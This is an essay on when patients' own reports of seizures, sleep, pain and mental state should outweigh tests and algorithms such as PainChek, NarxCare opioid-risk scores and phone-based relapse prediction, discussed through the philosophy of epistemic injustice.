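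Cook, Richardson and Schulze-Bonhage (2026), in *When seizure counts are not seizures*, describe a patient who says the seizures have stopped after a change of drug and asks to drive again. An empty diary is weak evidence that the seizures have stopped, particularly if the patient sleeps alone or used to have seizures without noticing them. They recommend asking relatives and looking at home videos, and hope for wider use of long-term monitors. All three report ties to companies, some of which make such monitors. But a monitor cannot show whether the new drug makes the patient too drowsy to work, or whether the patient would accept that drowsiness in return for fewer seizures.

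### Sleep that feels like wakefulness

People with insomnia tend to report less sleep than recordings show. The standard recording, polysomnography, uses an EEG and other sensors to divide the night into stages of sleep and wakefulness. Some people sleep normally by this measure but say they hardly slept. Doctors diagnose insomnia from the patient's complaint alone. *Sleep State Misperception in Insomnia* defends this practice as a reflection of what the disorder is. According to *Insomnia subtypes characterised by objective sleep duration and NREM spectral power*, polysomnography is not recommended for diagnosing insomnia because it does not improve the diagnosis.

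A complaint of poor sleep usually contains two claims, one about what happened and one about what the patient experienced. A good recording can correct the claim "I slept three hours." But a normal recording does not contradict "I felt awake all night" unless a person cannot feel awake while meeting the machine's criteria for sleep.

Several researchers now suspect that the standard sleep recording misses something. *Reconsidering sleep perception in insomnia* (Stephan and Siclari, 2023) reviews evidence that good sleepers often feel awake early in the night but almost never in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage of the most vivid dreams, whereas some patients with insomnia still feel awake in REM sleep. Standard measures mostly failed to distinguish these patients from good sleepers, but finer analysis of the EEG found signs of greater brain activity associated with feeling awake.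 Scientific American's *Up All Night?* describes later experiments in which researchers used 256 electrodes instead of the usual six to 20 and woke people about 26 times a night. Those with this kind of insomnia had bursts of fast brain waves during REM sleep, and on waking they described ordinary thoughts, such as adding lettuce to a shopping list.

Machine learning also gives some reason to think that sleep recordings contain relevant information that the usual summary discards. *Polysomnography in Transition* describes a re-analysis of recordings from 347 people with insomnia, 59 of whom misperceived their sleep, and 89 good sleepers. An algorithm that used details of the EEG as well as the usual sleep stages could distinguish patients from good sleepers, although the differences between the groups may not be what makes patients feel awake.

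*Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder* (Schneider, Fehér and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this account less well. The researchers woke 30 patients and 30 good sleepers from non-REM sleep, 559 times in all, and asked whether they had just been awake or asleep. Patients said "awake" 59.4 percent of the time and good sleepers 49.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Fast brain activity before waking predicted the answer "awake" in both groups. The patients' sleep did not differ from the good sleepers' on any of the detailed measures.

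Two features of the study limit what it can show about severe misperception. It tested only non-REM sleep, whereas the review found the clearest difference in REM. Its patients were also fairly accurate about the night as a whole, estimating on average 101 percent of their recorded sleep, while good sleepers overestimated theirs at 109 percent. No participant reported less than 60 percent of their recorded sleep, a cut-off earlier researchers had used to define misperception. The study was also small, and Schneider and colleagues estimate that it would take 154 participants to establish a difference as small as the one they saw.

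The groups differed far more on questionnaires about sleep in general than on answers given on waking. This suggests that part of the complaint forms later, when patients look back on the night and worry about it. If so, patients may be right that they felt awake but overestimate how much sleep they lost. A doctor who answers "the test shows you slept seven hours" corrects the estimate but leaves the feeling unexplained. A watch reading also leaves it unexplained, and watches usually infer sleep from movement and pulse without recording brain activity.

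### A model that learned from patients' pain

In knee osteoarthritis, the joint's cartilage and bone deteriorate. Radiologists commonly grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4 using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957 and is based on bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain on average than other patients with the same grade. Someone who trusts the grade might conclude that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, perhaps from stress, or that these patients overstate their pain.

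Emma Pierson and colleagues tested that conclusion in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They used X-rays from more than 4,000 people in a US study of osteoarthritis who had also answered a questionnaire about knee pain. They trained a model to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, whereas most models for such images are trained to reproduce the radiologist's grade. The ground-truth label was therefore the patient's testimony. The researchers then compared how much of the racial gap in pain the model's predictions and the radiologists' grades each accounted for, using patients whose data were not used in training.

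Black patients had more pain on average than other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of this gap, and the model's predictions accounted for 43 percent. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education. Models trained on a less diverse set of patients accounted for less of the gap.

If the extra pain were unrelated to the knee, a knee X-ray should not help predict it, unless the model was using the image to recognise something else, such as the patient's race. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that models can identify a patient's recorded race from X-rays, even though radiologists cannot. A model that recognised race and predicted more pain for Black patients would also shrink the unexplained gap, without finding anything wrong in their knees.

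In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling demonstrated a similar danger by training models to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans from knee X-rays in the same osteoarthritis study. The models did better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although nothing in a knee should reveal either. They had probably picked up traces of who the patients were or where the X-rays were taken.

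The beer result means that accurate predictions alone are not enough to locate the source of the pain, though it does not show that the pain model took the same shortcut. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing patients of the same race at a single hospital, where the model could not rely on differences between racial groups or hospitals. Researchers could also look for a physical feature, such as inflammation on an MRI scan, that the model's score reflects and the Kellgren–Lawrence grade leaves out.

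Even with this doubt, the study weakens the case for dismissing patients whose X-rays look mild. Pain beyond what the grade predicts may come from damage the grade does not record. Doctors consider the severity of damage when they decide whom to refer for a knee replacement, so patients whose pain the grade underestimates may be less likely to get one.

### What a negative test leaves open

A doctor who concludes that nothing is wrong because a test found nothing assumes that the test could have detected the problem, that it ran at the right time, and that no other condition could explain the symptoms. The second assumption is false in the earlier example of a watch that records between episodes. With seizures, even a single type of test can vary greatly in its ability to detect the problem.

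Viana and colleagues could not match 140 diary entries to a seizure on the recording. Of these, 68 percent described seizures in which the patient stayed aware. Even a full set of scalp electrodes often fails to detect such seizures, because the activity may be confined to a small or deep area of the brain, and this device had only two channels on one side of the head. The lack of a recorded seizure is therefore weak evidence that the patient was wrong. In the absence-seizure study, only 24 percent of the 759 reported seizures had a matching EEG pattern. But a typical absence seizure produces a widespread pattern that scalp electrodes detect well, so the lack of one is good evidence that the patient had experienced something else.

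Ruling out one explanation also makes the others more likely. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's abdominal pain has a 40 percent chance of coming from gallstones, 20 percent from an ulcer and 40 percent from some other cause. If a scan rules out gallstones, the chance of an ulcer rises to 20 ÷ 60, or 33 percent, and the chance of some other cause rises to 67 percent. The doctor now has more reason to look for an ulcer, and nothing in the scan contradicts the patient's report of pain.

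The opposite error is to treat a report of pain as proof of its cause. A worn hip can cause pain that the patient feels in the knee, and a surgeon who operated on the knee because the patient was sincere would do harm. The International Association for the Study of Pain's revised 2020 definition of pain helps to avoid both errors. It describes pain as an experience, distinct from activity in the sensory nerves, and adds that clinicians should respect a person's report of it. A clinician can therefore respect the report without assuming a particular physical cause.

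Many reported seizures likewise have another explanation. In *Over- and underreporting of seizures*, Hannon, Fernandes and colleagues examined 21,024 events from 3,407 people referred by their doctors for home monitoring. Cook and colleagues count 12,239 events with no visible sign on the video or EEG, and only 2,057 confirmed epileptic seizures that patients reported. Many of these people turned out not to have epilepsy. Some of the unexplained events may have been seizures that the electrodes could not detect, and others may have been panic attacks or fainting. Something happened to these patients, but a doctor who took every report as an epileptic seizure would prescribe stronger drugs that could not help and might cause side effects.

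### Engaging with a report before challenging it

Even a doctor who avoids both errors can handle a patient's report badly. Bortolotti (2025) argues in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine* that clinicians should explore what a patient says about feelings, intentions or concerns before they challenge or reinterpret it. She draws on video recordings of young people who went to UK emergency services in a mental health crisis.

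One patient, whom the researchers call Robert, said he felt miserable and suicidal. The practitioner remarked that his expression varied and that he sometimes smiled, then asked whether he would have ended his life that night. Robert said he would not have done it that night. The practitioner suggested there had been a miscommunication about his being suicidal, and Robert replied that he was suicidal. Another patient, Gemma, said she felt unable to eat, and the practitioner encouraged her to eat what she fancied. Neither practitioner asked much about why the patient described the problem that way.

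Bortolotti thinks clinicians should need more evidence to challenge a patient's report of a feeling than to challenge other reports, because speakers have the most authority when they describe how things seem to them. A smile is poor evidence against misery, because unhappy people also smile, often out of politeness. Asking Robert whether he would have acted that night was a reasonable way to assess immediate danger, but his answer did not settle whether he was suicidal.

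Bortolotti's argument for listening first is partly practical. Clinicians who reinterpret a report too soon may lose information they need for the diagnosis, and patients who feel disbelieved may ignore the advice or not return. Robert went back to the emergency department twice, once after an overdose. Three months after her visit, Gemma had lost much more weight and met the criteria for anorexia. Bortolotti acknowledges that a better conversation might not have prevented this, and that two extracts cannot show how common the problem is.

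Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim object that advocates of this approach would have psychiatrists believe whatever patients say. They describe a depressed man who denies a recent suicide attempt but has a nearly toxic level of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in his blood and marks around his neck that suggest hanging. Bortolotti replies that justice requires clinicians to be open-minded, not credulous, and that they can listen properly to a patient and still disagree.

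In this case the clinicians clearly owe it to the man to challenge his denial. He is denying an event, and he has less authority about events than about his own mood. Two independent physical findings contradict him, and he could die if his denial is false. The clinicians can repeat the blood test and treat the overdose at once while asking him how he got the marks, and they can do all of this without accusing him of lying.

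The driver with an empty seizure diary is a less dramatic case of the same kind. The doctor can accept that the patient noticed no seizures, explain that many people do not notice theirs, and ask for a recording or a witness before agreeing that it is safe to drive. It is harder to justify a challenge when the only ground for it is that the patient seems like the kind of person who exaggerates. (The next section deals with prejudice of this sort.)

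### Pain in people who cannot speak

Robert's practitioner judged a feeling from a face, although Robert was there to describe it. Software now judges pain from faces when the patient can't, for example because of advanced dementia. PainChek, an app that many care homes use, works in three steps:

1. A phone camera films the resident's face for a few seconds, and the software looks for nine small movements that people tend to make in pain, such as lowering the brow.
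2. A carer answers yes-or-no questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and physical condition.
3. The app counts the signs present, up to 42, and classifies the pain. A total of 7 or more counts as at least mild pain, and 16 or more as severe.

The automated part of the app's assessment can contribute at most 9 of the 42 points, so the software alone can never classify pain as worse than mild. The rest depends on how well the carer observes the resident, so the final score still relies mostly on human judgement. The app may, however, make assessments more regular and easier to compare from day to day.

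Nobody can check the score against what the resident would have said. Early studies compared the app with the Abbey Pain Scale, which staff also complete by watching the resident. Close agreement shows that the app can stand in for the scale, but both could miss the same pain if it has no outward signs. Other developers train models on people who can speak, such as patients filmed while moving a painful shoulder, and hope that the results carry over to people who cannot, but they may not. Babak Taati and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (2019) that software that locates facial features was less accurate on older people with dementia than on those without it.

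Clinicians should therefore treat a low pain score with the same caution as any other negative test. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and an intensive care patient given a muscle-paralysing drug cannot grimace at all. Sensors that track heart rate or sweating do not depend on facial movement, but they respond to fever, fear and medicines as well as pain.

Clinicians can also get evidence of pain by giving pain treatment and seeing whether the patient improves. In *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances in residents of nursing homes with dementia* (2011), Bettina Husebo and colleagues randomly assigned Norwegian nursing-home units, with 352 residents who had dementia and disturbed behaviour, to give either stepwise pain treatment or usual care for eight weeks. Pain treatment reduced agitation by 17 percent compared with usual care. Most of the treated residents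 received paracetamol, which is not a sedative, so untreated pain had probably caused some of the agitation.

Many people with dementia who cannot hold a conversation can still report pain by nodding, pointing to a sore place or answering a simple question, at least on good days. Carers should ask first and use the app when they get no usable answer. If a resident says her hip hurts and the app gives a total of 4, the carer should examine the hip.

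## When algorithms lower the credibility of patients

Doctors sometimes use an algorithm's reading to decide whether to believe a patient who can speak for herself. They are then treating the algorithm as the better source, unlike a carer who asks a resident about her hip before opening a pain app. Relying on the algorithm in this way can be reasonable if the reading is good evidence against what the patient says, but some philosophers argue that it is often an injustice.

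### Two kinds of epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* for a wrong done to people as knowers. Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. A doctor commits it if he discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. Society lacks those concepts because the group these people belong to had little say in shaping them. Fricker's example is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women struggled to describe what was happening to them, and others called it flirting.

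Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd extended both ideas to illness in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014). They argued that clinicians may presume that illness makes people confused or over-emotional, and that medicine undervalues patients' reports when they are not put in medical language. In their opening case, a doctor is stitching a woman after childbirth. She says it really hurts and asks about anaesthetic, and he calmly replies that there is no need because he has nearly finished.

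Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, point out that the doctor may have believed her. If he had one stitch left, an injection of anaesthetic would have hurt more than the stitch. His fault would then have been failing to explain himself. A patient's words can go unheeded for several reasons, and only some of them are epistemic injustices:

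| | Why the patient's report has little effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial injustice | The hearer is prejudiced | A doctor assumes that a Black patient feels less pain |
| Hermeneutical injustice | The concepts needed to understand it are missing | A patient has a condition that medicine has not yet recognised |
| Honest mistake | The evidence available was misleading | A doctor doubts an improbable story that turns out to be true |
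| Justified doubt | There is good evidence against it | A man denies an overdose, but his blood contains a nearly toxic level of the drug |

Researchers disagree about when doubting a patient is an epistemic injustice. A young man on a psychiatric ward in Munich said he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist took this for a delusion, but it was true. Some philosophers treat the case as an epistemic injustice, while Nielsen and colleagues think it may have been an innocent error, because the claim was so unlikely that an unprejudiced listener might have doubted it too. The psychiatrist would be harder to excuse if he could easily have checked the claim but didn't because it came from a psychiatric patient.

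### Opioid-risk scores

The best-known argument that software causes testimonial injustice concerns opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. US states record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense in databases called prescription drug monitoring programs. Bamboo Health's NarxCare software turns these records into scores from 000 to 999. Bamboo Health (2023) describes two types of score. Narx Scores reflect a patient's past exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and take account of overlapping prescriptions and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. The Overdose Risk Score uses dispensing history and "patient characteristics" to indicate the risk of an unintentional overdose.

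In July 2020, a hospital discharged a woman known as Kathryn while she was in severe pain, telling her that she probably did not realise how high her risk scores were. Pharmacies also turned her away. She knew that she had never misused drugs, but could not get anyone to act on this. Maia Szalavitz, who reported the case in *Wired* in 2021, found that the scores were probably high because Kathryn had two dogs that took opioids and sedatives, and the database lists a pet's prescriptions under its owner's name.

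Bamboo Health's *External Validation of NarxCare as Useful Clinical Decision Support Tool* acknowledges that no independent validation of the scores was published until 2021. That year, *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program*, by Gerald Cochran and colleagues, tested the narcotic score on adults collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies and compared it with ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire about alcohol, tobacco and drug use.

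| Share of all participants | Low risk on the questionnaire | Moderate or high risk on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 37.0 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Moderate or high score | 17.2 percent | 32.3 percent |

The score therefore flagged about 71 percent of the people whom the questionnaire rated at moderate or high risk, and 32 percent of those it rated at low risk. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which is weak evidence. If a doctor estimates a patient's risk of misuse at 10 percent before seeing the score, a raised score should increase that to about 20 percent, so about four out of five patients with raised scores would be telling the truth if they denied misuse. The researchers chose the cut-offs using data from this study, so the score may be less accurate elsewhere.

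The people whom the score flagged despite low-risk answers were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This is unsurprising, since a person with a painful illness may see several specialists and collect several prescriptions. A high score can result partly from the condition the patient is describing, so a doctor who treats it as a reason to doubt the pain is taking a possible effect of the pain as evidence against it.

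The answers to ASSIST are also patient testimony. Cochran and colleagues could test the score only by assuming that patients mostly told the truth about their drug use. People may be franker with a researcher than with a doctor who controls their supply, so the study does not show that doctors should believe every denial. But it is hard to argue that a score deserves more trust than patients in general when validating it depended on trusting them.

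Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* is more favourable, quoting the study's conclusion that the score could serve as an "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". That is compatible with the figures, because a screening test only has to pick out people for a closer look, but a screening result would not justify refusing treatment. Nevada PMP's *Explain the Overdose Risk Score* states that clinicians should not provide or refuse medication solely because of anything in a NarxCare report.

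### Pozzi's argument

Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors use the scores very differently in practice. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Pain often has no visible cause, so a doctor who must decide whether to believe a patient looks for markers of trustworthiness, signs that the person is reliable.
2. Doctors treat the risk score as such a marker, and give it more weight than the patient's own account.
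3. The score is not a good enough reason to doubt the individual patient.
4. The patient cannot examine the score or answer it effectively.
5. Doctors therefore withdraw credibility without justification, which is testimonial injustice.

The first step is plausible, and Pozzi accepts that doctors may disregard testimony when they have valid reasons to distrust it. Her main evidence for the second step is a study by Gillian Leichtling and colleagues (2017), in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying database profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable. However, a profile includes the prescriptions themselves, so a doctor who sees that a patient obtained the same drug from four prescribers last month has a reason for concern that does not depend on a score.

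A doctor who refuses to prescribe also does not necessarily disbelieve the patient. Pozzi notes that doctors whom the authorities label as overprescribers can face legal action. A doctor who fears this may fully believe a patient and still refuse. The patient still suffers, but here the cause is the doctor's fear of punishment, and a more accurate score might not change the decision.

McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, describe a hypothetical case that fits Pozzi's argument better. A surgical patient has managed pain from endometriosis (a disease of tissue resembling the womb's lining) with occasional opioids for over a decade. A model rates her at high risk of addiction. Her physician knows that the model is widely used, assumes that she is an unreliable narrator, and refuses her opioids. Here the physician does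 stop believing her because of the score. The physician also ignores the strong evidence of her ten years without trouble.

For the third step, Pozzi argues that the scores rest on correlations in a population, and that it is illegitimate to apply them to an individual without considering that person's situation. Taken strictly, this would rule out most medical tests, since a positive predictive value also describes a group. Her argument is stronger as a claim about how much weight doctors should give a score. A score with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 is too weak to outweigh a detailed and consistent history that a doctor could check with a phone call.

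Pozzi, drawing on the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, also objects that such systems may use criminal history, which would count against racial minorities whom the police watch more closely. It is unclear how far this objection applies to NarxCare, because Bamboo Health's description of the Narx Scores mentions only prescriptions, and its description of the Overdose Risk Score uses the vague phrase "patient characteristics".

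The fourth step depends on what a patient can find out. Pozzi says the company has refused to reveal the nature and weight of the factors behind the scores. NarxCare now shows clinicians the main factors contributing to an Overdose Risk Score, and the user manual from Idaho DOPL (2024), the state's licensing division, has sections on how the Narx Score is computed. The system is therefore less secret than it was, at least for clinicians. But a patient in an emergency department is unlikely to have read the manual, and in some cases patients did not even know that a score had influenced the refusal. Kathryn could have explained about her dogs only if somebody had shown her the list of prescriptions. (A later section covers rights to challenge a score.)

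### Whether a score can be prejudiced

Under Fricker's definition, giving a speaker too little credibility is testimonial injustice only if it comes from the hearer's prejudice. A score has no beliefs about anyone, and a doctor who trusts it may have no prejudice against the patient. Nielsen and colleagues stress that Fricker excludes innocent error and "epistemic bad luck", and on that reading Kathryn may just have been unlucky in her data.

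Pozzi replies that the injustice becomes structural. She quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that institutions can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to. When hospitals and pharmacies make a faulty score part of their routine, an individual doctor can do little about it. Pozzi admits that human judgements of credibility can be just as biased. But an unbiased colleague can correct one doctor's prejudice, whereas the same score is available wherever the patient seeks care. Kathryn could go to a second pharmacy, but the pharmacist there could see the same score, so the second opinion was not independent.

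This reply shows why a bad score can do more damage than a bad doctor, but not that the damage comes from prejudice, so Pozzi has in effect widened Fricker's definition to cover institutions. Her case could still fit the original definition in two ways. Prejudice may have shaped the data, for example if doctors in the past recorded more suspicions about poor patients. Or a hospital may already suspect anyone who asks for opioids, and so accept weak evidence against people in pain that it would never accept against others. Either would have to be shown for a particular score. Entering a pet's prescriptions in the wrong record involves no prejudice, but a hospital that gives patients no way to correct such errors still treats them badly.

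Pozzi also describes a wrong that can occur even when no one doubts the patient. In the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare project's *Automated epistemic objectification in healthcare* (2024), she considers a system that recommends a treatment contrary to a patient's values and cannot take the patient's reply into account. She argues that this risks reducing the patient to an object of medical action. She adds that doctors cannot always prevent this by ignoring the recommendation, because some depend on such systems and cannot in practice override them. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that people cannot properly control medical software unless those who develop and use it address imbalances of power.

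### Inferring mental illness from a phone

Digital phenotyping means using data from phones, watches and other devices to infer a person's health. In psychiatry, the data may include movement, calls, typing and sleep. Philip Henson and colleagues (2021) used it to predict relapses of schizophrenia. For three to six months, they collected phone data and survey answers from 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 without it. Software estimated each person's normal patterns and flagged days that departed from them. The researchers reported a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 75 percent.

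Slack and Barclay (2023) warn that software that monitors psychiatric patients for relapse will encourage clinicians to dismiss what patients say. These patients already have little credibility, particularly if they have had delusions. Psychiatry also has no blood test or scan for depression or schizophrenia, so clinicians may give too much weight to data that look objective. A person with a broken leg goes out less and sees fewer people, which software could mistake for a relapse. The person can explain, but clinicians sometimes treat a patient's denial of illness as a symptom of it. Slack and Barclay give the example of Andrew, a man with a history of psychosis. Staff detained him on a psychiatric ward because he was excessively polite and wore a suit to his grandmother's funeral, which they took as a sign of grandiosity.

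Some arithmetic supports their worry. Suppose a clinic checks patients 1,000 times, and a relapse is coming in 100 of these cases. With Henson's figures, the software gives 89 correct warnings and 225 false ones, so only 28 percent of warnings are right. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that 95 percent of well patients and 60 percent of relapsing patients would say that nothing is wrong. A flagged patient's denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63, and lowers the probability of relapse from 28 to 20 percent. Poor insight can make a denial very weak evidence against relapse. But a denial could count as evidence of relapse only if relapsing patients denied being ill more often than well patients did, which is hardly possible when nearly all well patients deny it.

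Lalumera (2025), in *Ameliorating Epistemic Injustice with Digital Health Technologies*, argues that digital health technology can also help patients to be believed. Her example is an invented professor in her forties who misses deadlines, overspends and feels that her ideas slip away. The professor suspects she has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but a psychiatrist rejects the idea because her test results are average and her life looks successful. Years later, an app records impulsive spending, periods of intense focus and long unproductive stretches. These records, together with her own account and standard tests, lead to an ADHD diagnosis. Lalumera thinks the first psychiatrist gave the professor too little credibility partly because of a stereotype that attractive, successful people cannot really be struggling.

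Lalumera also answers the critics. She argues that a device overrides patients only if clinicians give it absolute epistemic priority, meaning that its result always outweighs every other kind of evidence, and that no medical test deserves such priority. A laboratory pregnancy test, which she says is 99 percent accurate, may reasonably outweigh someone's statement that they are not pregnant, but a physical test for a torn knee cartilage, which is about 70 percent accurate, should not outweigh the patient's history. She adds that even a very accurate result does not settle what to do. When a hospital turns away a suicidal patient because a model predicts low risk, Lalumera calls this bad medicine, not a fault in the tool.

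Lalumera is right that nothing about the technology forces clinicians to misuse it. But Slack and Barclay are predicting what busy clinicians will do, and a principle about what clinicians should do does not refute that prediction. The experiments on automation bias showed that clinicians can follow wrong advice even after training, so it is not safe to assume they will rely on each tool only as much as is warranted. Lalumera also describes Pozzi's opioid case, that of Kathryn, as fictional, although Pozzi presents it as real.

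The two sides disagree less about practice. Slack and Barclay accept that phone data could support a patient's claim that a drug is not working. They think a warning should only start a conversation and should never be the only ground for detaining someone. Lalumera admits that the technology is not yet reliable. One problem with her example is that the professor was believed only once the app's data supported her. If the app had recorded nothing unusual, her word would have counted for even less than before. A clinic that wants to improve patients' credibility would have to take the professor's account seriously before seeing the app's results.

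### Categories that harden

People who dispute an algorithm's output usually don't question its categories. For example, before an app can be right or wrong about whether someone has depression, somebody has to decide what counts as depression and which data indicate it. Slack and Barclay cite a review of 132 studies of data-driven tools in mental health, only four of which gave people with experience of mental illness a substantial part in design, evaluation or use.

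Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, calls the resulting danger epistemic calcification, the tendency of a system of knowledge to harden into a framework that is difficult to change. Developers choose labels and train a model on them. Hospitals then arrange their work around the model's output, which makes the model expensive to replace. Because companies want to sell the same product everywhere, the labels also spread to places where they may not fit.

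Hardalupas connects this with contributory injustice, a term from the philosopher Kristie Dotson. Hermeneutical injustice, as Fricker first described it, occurs when nobody has the right concepts, whereas contributory injustice occurs when a marginalised group has developed its own concepts but people with more power choose to ignore them. People who stayed ill after COVID-19 had this problem when doctors' categories did not allow for lasting symptoms. They collected their own evidence and helped to establish the condition now known as long COVID. A diagnostic model trained before then could not have produced this diagnosis, because no training case had that label.

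One of her main examples is a US algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care, and its developers had used future medical costs to measure need. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Patients could not change their scores by telling their doctors how ill they felt, because the algorithm did not use their opinions as an input.

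When the researchers replaced cost with a measure that combined cost and health, the bias fell by 84 percent. Hardalupas takes the remaining bias as a sign that changing labels is not enough. But the result also gives some reason for hope, because the researchers found the error by comparing the score with other data, and a label is easier to change than the habits of thousands of doctors. The knee model that learned from patients' pain even gave reason to question an old category. Software makes a category harder to escape while it is in use, but it can also make the category's faults easier to measure. Calcification therefore seems to depend mostly on whether hospitals look for such faults and pay to correct them.

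### The dispute over chronic fatigue syndrome

Nielsen and colleagues think writers on health care claim epistemic injustice far too readily. They found no study that measured how common it is, yet many articles state as fact that it is widespread, often citing earlier articles that had only suggested it might be. The examples tend to be short cases that give only the patient's side or only an observer's. They also object to the portrayal of a "straw clinician" who believes psychotic patients can never say anything true. They add that doctors may set aside part of what a patient says because it is medically irrelevant, and that some illnesses, such as delirium, make people less reliable.

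Their criticism shows that nobody knows how common the problem is, not that it is rare. Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis (CFS/ME), illustrates how hard the problem is to measure. It causes disabling exhaustion that rest does not relieve, and no accepted test confirms it. Charlotte Blease, Carel and Keith Geraghty argued in 2017 that patients with CFS/ME suffer testimonial injustice, and quoted British general practitioners (GPs) who were reluctant to diagnose it. One warned that labelling a patient could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

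In *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Byrne (2020) replies that such remarks need not express prejudice. A GP may reasonably fear that a label for an incurable condition will change how patients see themselves and make them worse. The diagnosis is slow because doctors must first rule out other illnesses. Another GP would not refer patients to a specialist clinic because he thought it had nothing to offer them. Byrne accepts that people with CFS/ME are vulnerable to stereotyping, but warns that attributing doctors' doubts to prejudice could be unjust to the doctors and discourage research that patients need.

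Byrne is right that these quotations fit both readings. Other remarks are harder to defend, such as one GP's description of a personality type that is "chronic fatigue waiting to happen". A doctor can be unsure whether CFS/ME is one disease or several while fully believing that the patient is exhausted. Uncertainty about the disease is no reason to doubt the exhaustion, so a doctor who doubts it on that basis treats the patient unfairly, whether from prejudice or careless reasoning. Similarly, even if an opioid score is good evidence that someone is at risk of addiction, it is not evidence that their pain is invented.

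### Testing a score for unfairness

Nielsen and colleagues suggest that research should examine both patients' experiences and clinicians' biases. An experiment could also test how a particular score affects doctors' judgements. Doctors would watch the same recording of a patient who reports pain and denies misusing opioids. The researchers would randomly assign each doctor to see a high score, a low score or no score. The doctors would then estimate how likely it was that the denial was true and the pain real, and say separately whether they would prescribe. The researchers would also vary the patient's race, sex and psychiatric history while keeping the words the same.

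| Result with a high score | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Doctors still believe the patient but refuse to prescribe | Fear of sanctions or of causing an overdose, with no loss of credibility |
| Belief falls by as much as the score's accuracy supports | Justified doubt |
| Belief falls further, by the same amount for every group | Over-reliance on the score |
| Belief falls further for some groups, although the score is equally accurate for them | Prejudice, and so testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense |

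The score's likelihood ratio shows how large a drop in the patient's credibility is justified. If a raised score should move doctors' estimate of the risk of misuse from 10 to about 20 percent but moves it to 60, they are treating the score as evidence about six times as strong as it is. The score should hardly lower their belief that the pain is real.

An experiment like this tests only the doctors, so researchers would also have to check whether the score is less accurate for some groups. If it is, a doctor who gave the score the weight that its average accuracy supports would still believe those patients too little. Checking this requires evidence of patients' actual drug use that does not come from earlier doctors' suspicions, such as a confidential interview combined with drug tests.

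The experiment could also test whether patients can regain credibility by explaining a high score. Half of the doctors who saw a high score would hear the patient explain that the extra prescriptions were for her dogs, and would see the vet's records. If their estimates matched those of doctors who saw no score, a hospital could prevent much of the harm by showing patients the entries behind their scores and asking about them. If the explanation and records barely changed the estimates, the score would be lowering patients' credibility even after they had disproved it.

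## Patients who consult an algorithm themselves

Patients who consult a chatbot choose to use it, whereas Kathryn did not choose the software whose scores led pharmacies to turn her away. The chatbot's answer may also support them in a disagreement with their doctor. They may bring the doctor a diagnosis it suggested, or its interpretation of their test results, medical records or watch data.

### Chatbots with access to medical records

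More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps* reported the company's January figure as 230 million. The total includes people preparing for an appointment or planning a healthier routine, so it does not show how many want a diagnosis.

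In July 2026 OpenAI opened its health product to adults in the United States, including those who pay nothing. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on hospital records and data from Apple Health when it answers. Sada El-Balad's *ChatGPT Health يصل إلى أندرويد والكمبيوتر.. إليك أبرز المزايا والقيود* reports that OpenAI extended the product to Android phones in November, which lets it use data from Oura, Garmin and WHOOP devices. It remains limited to the United States, and OpenAI maintains that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. (The next section covers how device law treats software for patients.)

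Giving a chatbot access to medical records saves patients from remembering every test result, but it can introduce errors. OpenAI warns that a record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. Records also contain diagnoses from earlier doctors, and watch data may include notifications, so a chatbot answer that matches one of these may only be repeating it.

iXBT's *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians from 60 countries reviewed over 600,000 of ChatGPT Health's answers during two years of development. The article also points out that OpenAI has published no data on what happened to patients who used the product.

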